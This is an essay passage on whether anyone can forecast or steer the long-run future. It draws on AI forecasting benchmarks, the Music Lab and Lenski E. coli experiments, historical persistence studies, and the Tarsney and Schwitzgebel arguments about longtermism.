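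Later researchers used much richer data. In 2023 a team in Denmark described life2vec, a model similar to a language model. It represents a life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change of address. The team trained it on the official records of about six million people. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, with a reported accuracy of about 78 percent on a group in which about half had died.

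The Danish result does not show that the Fragile Families teams only needed more data. Illness often gives warning of death within four years, but there may be no similar warning of an eviction or a lost job six years ahead. The scores are also on different scales, because random guessing would be right half the time in the Danish test but would explain none of the variation in the American one. To measure what richer data add, researchers would have to predict the same outcomes for the same people, first with the survey data and then with the fuller records.

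### AI forecasters

Comparing AI systems with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, is the usual way to test whether more reading and faster analysis improve forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a continually updated test on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, and expert forecasters outperformed every AI model when it began. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up. The institute notes that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation.

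Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score they are compared with has not been updated for two years. In spring 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score at 0.039 on questions taken from prediction markets, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, says nobody has tested the claims of parity carefully enough to rule out luck or leaked answers.

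ForecastBench also gives entrants the current market price on some questions, and a forecaster can score well by copying it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, human or AI, had clearly beaten the price.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September AI systems came first, second and fifth in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. In February Metaculus (2026), which runs the tournament, had expected its professional forecasters to stay ahead of AI until mid-2027. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies says such results are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. The best AI systems are now probably about as good as the best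 humans on short-range questions, but nobody has shown that they are clearly better.

These tests cover short periods. The Metaculus Cup questions resolved within a season, and ForecastBench began in 2024, so it cannot yet have scored forecasts made more than about two years ahead. AI systems also make longer forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one system gives a 7 percent chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040, but nobody can score that forecast yet.

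An agent that wants to control the future also needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if it took a particular action. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, about a year ago AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and experts think they are still worse than top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what an action causes, because governments that adopt a policy may differ in other ways from those that do not.

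Skill can extend forecasts considerably over short periods. The Hindustan Times article describes research from 2015 in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Forecasters disagree about how much more skill can improve predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on sports and 6 percent on film revenues. The rest could be chance, though sport is a poor guide to other events because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. The essay puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans.

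If AI systems come to forecast better than humans, much of today's human error must come from ignorance or poor reasoning. If they stop improving at about the human level, the cause could be chance, or it could be that humans and AI systems rely on the same incomplete public information.

### Forecasts nobody can score yet

In 1997 Tetlock also asked forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years and within a hundred. The nuclear specialists' average answers were 11 percent and 40 percent, and the other forecasters' were 18 percent and 42 percent. The specialists scored better on the 25-year question because no one used a nuclear weapon, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Even if the true risk had been 5 percent a year, there would have been a 28 percent chance that no one used one in those 25 years, so the outcome is weak evidence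 about who judged the risk correctly. The hundred-year forecasts resolve in 2097.

*Forecasting Our World in Data* describes forecasts of technology, development and social progress over the next century, which Metaculus collected from the public and 20 professional forecasters. Nobody has yet scored a forecast of several centuries by modern methods, which require clear questions, stated probabilities and enough cases to separate skill from luck. These methods are recent, and Glenn Brier proposed his score for probability forecasts only in 1950.

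Researchers could try to test such forecasts on the past, but a historian who pretends to be living in 1600 already knows what happened next. An AI system trained only on texts from before 1600 would not know, provided no later information had leaked into its training. Even then, five thousand years of written history contain only 16 separate 300-year periods, and most left too few records to test anything but very broad predictions.

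## Whether small causes last, wash out or grow in history

Suppose someone does something today that slightly changes society. If later events always cancel such changes, nobody can steer the long-run future. If the changes all grow chaotically, everyone influences the distant future without choosing it. To steer it, an agent needs an effect that lasts and keeps its direction. For example, a push towards democracy would have to still favour democracy centuries later.

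Small differences in how well an effect persists matter a great deal over many generations. Suppose a small cause changes something, and each generation multiplies the size of that change by *a*. With 25-year generations, a thousand years is 40 generations, so the change becomes *a*^40 times as large. If *a* is 0.9, about 1.5 percent of the change remains. If *a* is 1, all of it remains, and if *a* is 1.1, it is about 45 times as large. Steady growth of this kind would help an agent, because the change keeps its original direction. In a chaotic system, a small change also grows, but its eventual direction depends on details nobody can measure.

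An effect may also last without mattering much. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines a society whose moral values follow a random walk, moving one step up or down in each period with equal probability. A one-step push upward raises their expected position by one step at every later date. But after 10,000 periods the random steps have typically moved the values about 100 steps up or down, so the push raises the probability of an above-average result by less than one percentage point.

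History happens only once, so nobody can see what would have happened without a particular cause. Researchers have therefore rerun much smaller histories.

### Eight versions of one market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, mostly recruits from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the other participants at random into eight "worlds", where each person also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world, so the worlds differed only by chance.

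The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and the second time in a single column with the most popular at the top. In all eight worlds of each experiment, the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. A song's share of downloads also varied more between these worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Watts later cited "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among the independent listeners but came first in one world and 40th in another.

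Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent listeners. Across the worlds, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. They conclude that prediction in such markets has limits that no amount of skill or information can remove, which is a little too strong. The experiment shows that knowing the songs and the listeners' general tastes is not enough, but someone who knew each listener's taste and order of arrival might have predicted better.

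A standard model shows how early accidents can have lasting effects. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first ball drawn is red, the expected final share of red is two-thirds, and if it is blue, one-third. The colour of the thousandth ball drawn changes the expected share by only a tenth of a percentage point. A person who could choose the first ball would therefore have a lasting effect in a known direction, even though they could not predict any later draw.

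*Leading the Herd astray* describes a similar attempt to steer a music market, in which researchers reversed the popularity rankings shown to 12,207 participants so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real, though the best songs recovered in the long run. An agent who controlled the rankings could therefore promote most songs without forecasting any listener's choice, but could not keep the best ones unpopular.

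These markets were much simpler than real ones. People could take part only once and could not discuss the songs, and there were no advertisers or critics. The experiments show how quickly identical societies can diverge, but they were too short to show whether such differences last for centuries.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski has rerun history over far more generations. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) describes twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that Lenski founded in 1988. The bacteria feed on a small supply of glucose. The liquid they grow in also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present.

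According to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, one of twelve populations evolved the ability to use citrate after about 31,000 generations, which would take humans some 775,000 years. Billions of mutations had occurred in each population by then. Yet Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that none of the other eleven had evolved the ability even after 30 years.

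In other ways the populations changed alike. All twelve evolved larger cells and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, and *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that each was still adapting after 61,500 generations. Someone who had studied one population could have predicted these changes in the others, but not which population would evolve the ability to use citrate, or when.

Lenski's team regularly froze samples, so Blount and colleagues could restart evolution from different dates. They tested whether the change required one very rare mutation, which could have occurred at any time, or depended on earlier mutations. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, nor among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. Some mutation must therefore have made citrate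 use more likely to evolve by about generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anyone could see its most important effect.

Even a long-lasting state may end. The citrate users became dominant, but some bacteria in the same population continued to live on glucose and on substances the citrate users released. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) reports that this second group died out after coexisting with the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations.

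The ability to use citrate evolved late and unpredictably in Lenski's flasks, but an agent who chose the right environment could produce it quickly and easily. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favoured the ability and obtained 46 separate strains that had it, some in as few as 12 generations.

Biologists still disagree about how predictable evolution is. *Evolution*, a review that argues for predictability, points out that separate forms of life often evolve the same solution. For example, two major groups of microbes independently evolved rotating tails for swimming. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* describes an experiment in which different populations acquired many of the same mutations, but whether a mutation was useful often depended on which mutations had come before it.

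### Traces of the past in economic data

Economists have looked for lasting effects in real societies. From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the mita, the Spanish colonial government forced more than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. In 2010 Melissa Dell compared districts in Peru on either side of the mita's boundary. Almost two centuries after the forced labour ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25 percent less than those outside, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common.

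In 2012, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported an even longer-lasting effect. German towns where people had massacred Jews during the Black Death, around 1349, had more anti-Jewish violence in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi Party. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, as we would expect if newcomers gradually diluted the old attitudes.

In 2019 the economic historian Morgan Kelly argued that many such results could be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so they do not count as independent evidence. Suppose 100 towns are spread evenly across five regions, and all the towns in a region share the same customs. If separate coin flips decide whether each region has a certain medieval custom and a certain modern one, the two customs will match in every region, or in none, one time in 16. A researcher who treated the 100 towns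 as independent would calculate the chance of this as less than one in 10^29.

Kelly tested 27 persistence studies from leading journals. He replaced each study's historical cause with random numbers, generated so that nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, these numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the real cause had. The real causes could also often "explain" random modern outcomes that Kelly had generated the same way.

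Defenders of this research reply that the best studies compare places that are near each other, so anything neighbours share cannot explain the differences. Dell compared districts close to a boundary, and Voigtländer and Voth also compared towns with their near neighbours. Dell also traced how the effect might have lasted. Districts inside the boundary had fewer large landowners, who elsewhere got roads built to bring their crops to market, and these districts still have poorer roads today. These are good replies for studies of this kind, but they do little to defend studies that compare whole countries.

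Even the studies that pass Kelly's test cannot show how often causes persist, because economists are more likely to notice and publish effects that lasted than ones that disappeared. Nobody planned the lasting effects either. The officials who set up the mita wanted silver, and did not intend for children to be shorter four centuries later.

### How long a difference lasts

Tarsney models an attempt to move the world into a better state, in the hope that it will stay there and would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. Later events can cancel the difference, either by undoing the improvement or because they would have produced it anyway. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord points out that farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so preventing its first invention would probably only have delayed it. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, so preventing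 its invention might have made a longer-lasting difference.

Let r be the yearly rate at which events of either kind occur. If r is constant, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is

e^(−rt).

Adding up these chances over all future time gives the expected duration:

∫ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r.

The difference lasts 1/r years on average, which is a thousand years if r is one in a thousand and a million years if r is one in a million.

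Tarsney applies this to a gift of \$1 million. If the donor spends it on public health in poor countries, it buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. The donor could instead spend it on preventing human extinction. Tarsney assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour to this for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. The gift pays for about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^(−14). He counts only benefits more than a thousand years from now, and assumes that civilisation on Earth will continue to produce about 6 billion years of healthy life each year. That is 600,000 times what the health programme would achieve, so the value of preventing extinction, relative to that of the health programme, is about

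2 × 10^(−14) × 600,000 / r = 1.2 × 10^(−8) / r.

He also considers a future in which people settle other stars, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach then grows roughly with the cube of time. Since the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, dividing r by ten can multiply the gift's value by ten thousand.

| Yearly rate r | Expected duration | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Relative value, Earth only | Relative value, with settlement of other stars |
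|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,000 years | 0.005% | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| One in a million | 1 million years | 99% | 0.012 | 47 million |

A relative value above 1 means that preventing extinction does more good than the health programme. If people settle other stars, the value exceeds 1 only if r is below about one in 7,400 per year, which Tarsney finds plausible but not obvious. If they stay on Earth, r must be below about one in 83 million per year, which he considers extremely demanding. But his other assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and more generous ones would make both thresholds much easier to meet.

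Uncertainty about r also favours the gift. If there is a one in a thousand chance that people will settle other stars, and a one in a thousand chance that r would then be one in a million or less, preventing extinction is still worth about 47 times as much as the health programme. But almost all of this value comes from a very unlikely future, and Tarsney doubts whether people should base decisions on such small probabilities. He concludes that the case for working on the far future holds if we maximise expected value. Even then, we should perhaps think in terms of thousands or millions of years, not billions.

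The model gives a clearer account of how long a difference lasts than of whether anyone can make one. Tarsney accepts that people in a chaotic world might be almost unable to predict the effects of their actions even decades ahead. In that case, the gift might raise the chance of survival by much less than he assumes.

He nevertheless thinks ignorance is a greater obstacle than weakness. Suppose someone with ordinary human abilities knew the true odds of every outcome of every action. They could write a book of instructions for the most important people and institutions, with new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow it. But this person would know almost as much as Laplace's intelligence. In a chaotic world, the odds depend on details too small for any physical agent to measure, so the example does not show what a real agent could do by learning more.

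### The washout argument

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we cannot justifiably believe that anything we do now will have more than a negligible good influence a billion years from now. For an action to make such a difference, every link in a long chain of events has to hold. If the chain has a 50 percent chance of breaking each century, the chance that it lasts a billion years is about one in 10^3,000,000. Even if it had only a 1 percent chance of breaking every million years, the chance would be about one in 23,000.

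This second case is almost the same as Tarsney's model with r at one in 100 million. At that rate, if people settle other stars, Tarsney's gift is worth about 450 billion times as much as the health programme, and 99 percent of its value comes within the first billion years. The two arguments are therefore compatible. Schwitzgebel thinks that some present actions may have consequences that remain good, on balance, for a thousand years, so he supports work on the risks from AI and climate change.

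Another of his arguments applies however quickly effects fade. If there is any chance that the universe lasts forever and that each action has infinitely many good and bad effects, an action's expected value includes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. This is a problem for people who want to add up all the consequences of an action, but it does not show that any particular effect will disappear.

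### Extinction and other lasting states

The usual reply to the washout argument is that some states are very hard to leave. Ord gives human extinction as the clearest example, because it could happen in our own time, nobody could recover from it, and people could prevent it by working together. Extinction would also last without anyone maintaining it. Tarsney assumes that the chance of another intelligent species replacing us, from Earth or elsewhere, is at most one in a million per year. Schwitzgebel accepts that if we could destroy the whole planet, we could reasonably expect to affect the next billion years.

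But causing extinction has a much more lasting effect than preventing it, because people who survive one danger still face the next. An agent that wants to preserve civilisation therefore has to keep succeeding, since a single failure can end it. If the risk of extinction is 2 percent per century, preventing it today gives humanity about 5,000 more years on average. The benefit lasts for millions of years only if the risk later falls to a very low level.

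Tarsney expects improvements in institutions or values to be less persistent than survival, because later generations could undo them or make the same improvements without our help. Half of national constitutions fail within 19 years, which gives an r of about 0.036 and an expected duration of 27 years. Deliberate lock-in would be an exception, if anyone could achieve it.

### Knowing which way an effect points

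A lasting effect is of no use to someone who cannot tell whether it will be good or bad. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman gave the example of a bandit in southern Germany in about 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman out of compassion. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that most acts have enormous consequences because they affect who is later born, and that we can foresee only a tiny part of those consequences. If the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

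*How fragile was history?* explains why trivial acts can change who is born. A man produces about 100 million genetically different sperm at a time, so a short delay in conception almost certainly leads to a different child. That child affects when other people meet and conceive. The essay suggests that none of us would exist if Genghis Khan's parents had waited until the next morning to have sex.

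One reader replied that such effects are completely unpredictable, so they give us no reason to change a decision. Hilary Greaves made a similar argument in 2016, but only for some cases. If we help a stranger cross the road, this may one day lead to a disaster, but refusing is just as likely to. We have no evidence either way, so the possibilities cancel. In other cases we have evidence on both sides and cannot weigh it. Mosquito nets save children's lives, which may make the future population larger or smaller, and a larger population may be good or bad for later generations. Greaves thought the reasons in such cases do not simply cancel.

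A far more knowledgeable agent might settle the question about mosquito nets, because it concerns averages such as birth rates and incomes. Such an agent still could not have foreseen the consequences of the bandit's mercy, because they depended on a long series of individual conceptions.

Schwitzgebel argues that we are not even sure that a nuclear war would be bad for the very distant future. Suppose humanity has a 2 percent risk of extinction per century, and a nuclear war now would have a 5 percent chance of killing everyone but would otherwise frighten the survivors into reducing the risk to 1.9 percent per century. The war would then raise humanity's chance of surviving for 10,000 years from 13.3 to 14.0 percent. Schwitzgebel does not recommend a war, but argues that people can easily invent such stories and have no good way of telling which are true. His argument is convincing about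 the distant future, but a nuclear war would certainly be a disaster for people alive now.

Whether a lasting change does good or harm sometimes depends on a single unknown fact. Ord considers an advance in progress that lets humanity reach every later stage a year early. If something outside human control, such as the Sun, ends civilisation on a fixed date, people get one more year at the final level of wellbeing and one fewer at today's level. But if civilisation destroys itself at a certain stage of development, that stage also comes a year early, and people lose a year without gaining another.

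### Between rigid and fragile history

*How fragile was history?* suggests that people can shape the long-run future only if history is neither too rigid nor too fragile. No effort could change a future determined by fixed laws, and nobody could predict what their efforts would do if every detail mattered.

A simple model supports this. Suppose that civilisation will settle into the better of two lasting states if some quantity ends up above zero. The quantity is now −5, an agent can raise it by 1, and later events will move it up or down at random. If those random changes follow the usual bell-shaped curve, the agent's push has the following effect:

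| Typical size of later changes | Chance of the better state without the push | Chance with the push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| 100 | 48.0% | 48.4% |

The push helps most when later changes are of moderate size. If they are small, the quantity can't reach the better state even with the push, and if they are very large, the push makes little difference. But if the quantity started close to zero, at −0.5, and later changes were typically 0.1, the same push would make the better state almost certain.

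Some parts of history seem more sensitive to small causes than others. The essay argues that if Einstein had never been born, someone else would eventually have discovered relativity, but nobody else would have written *The Brothers Karamazov*. The major religions would probably also have been very different without their founders. One reader suggested that heredity limits how much the accidents of conception matter, since a different child of the same parents would often have similar abilities. The author replied that siblings vary widely, and that the other child would have had an even chance of being the opposite sex, which could have changed who inherited a throne.

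Political organisation also affects how much such accidents matter. *Contingency and History* (2022) identifies the rise of command-and-control institutions as an important source of contingency in history. When thousands of people make separate decisions, many of their quirks cancel out, but a ruler's quirks can affect everyone. If power becomes more concentrated, the person who holds it can do more to steer history, and history depends more on who that person happens to be.
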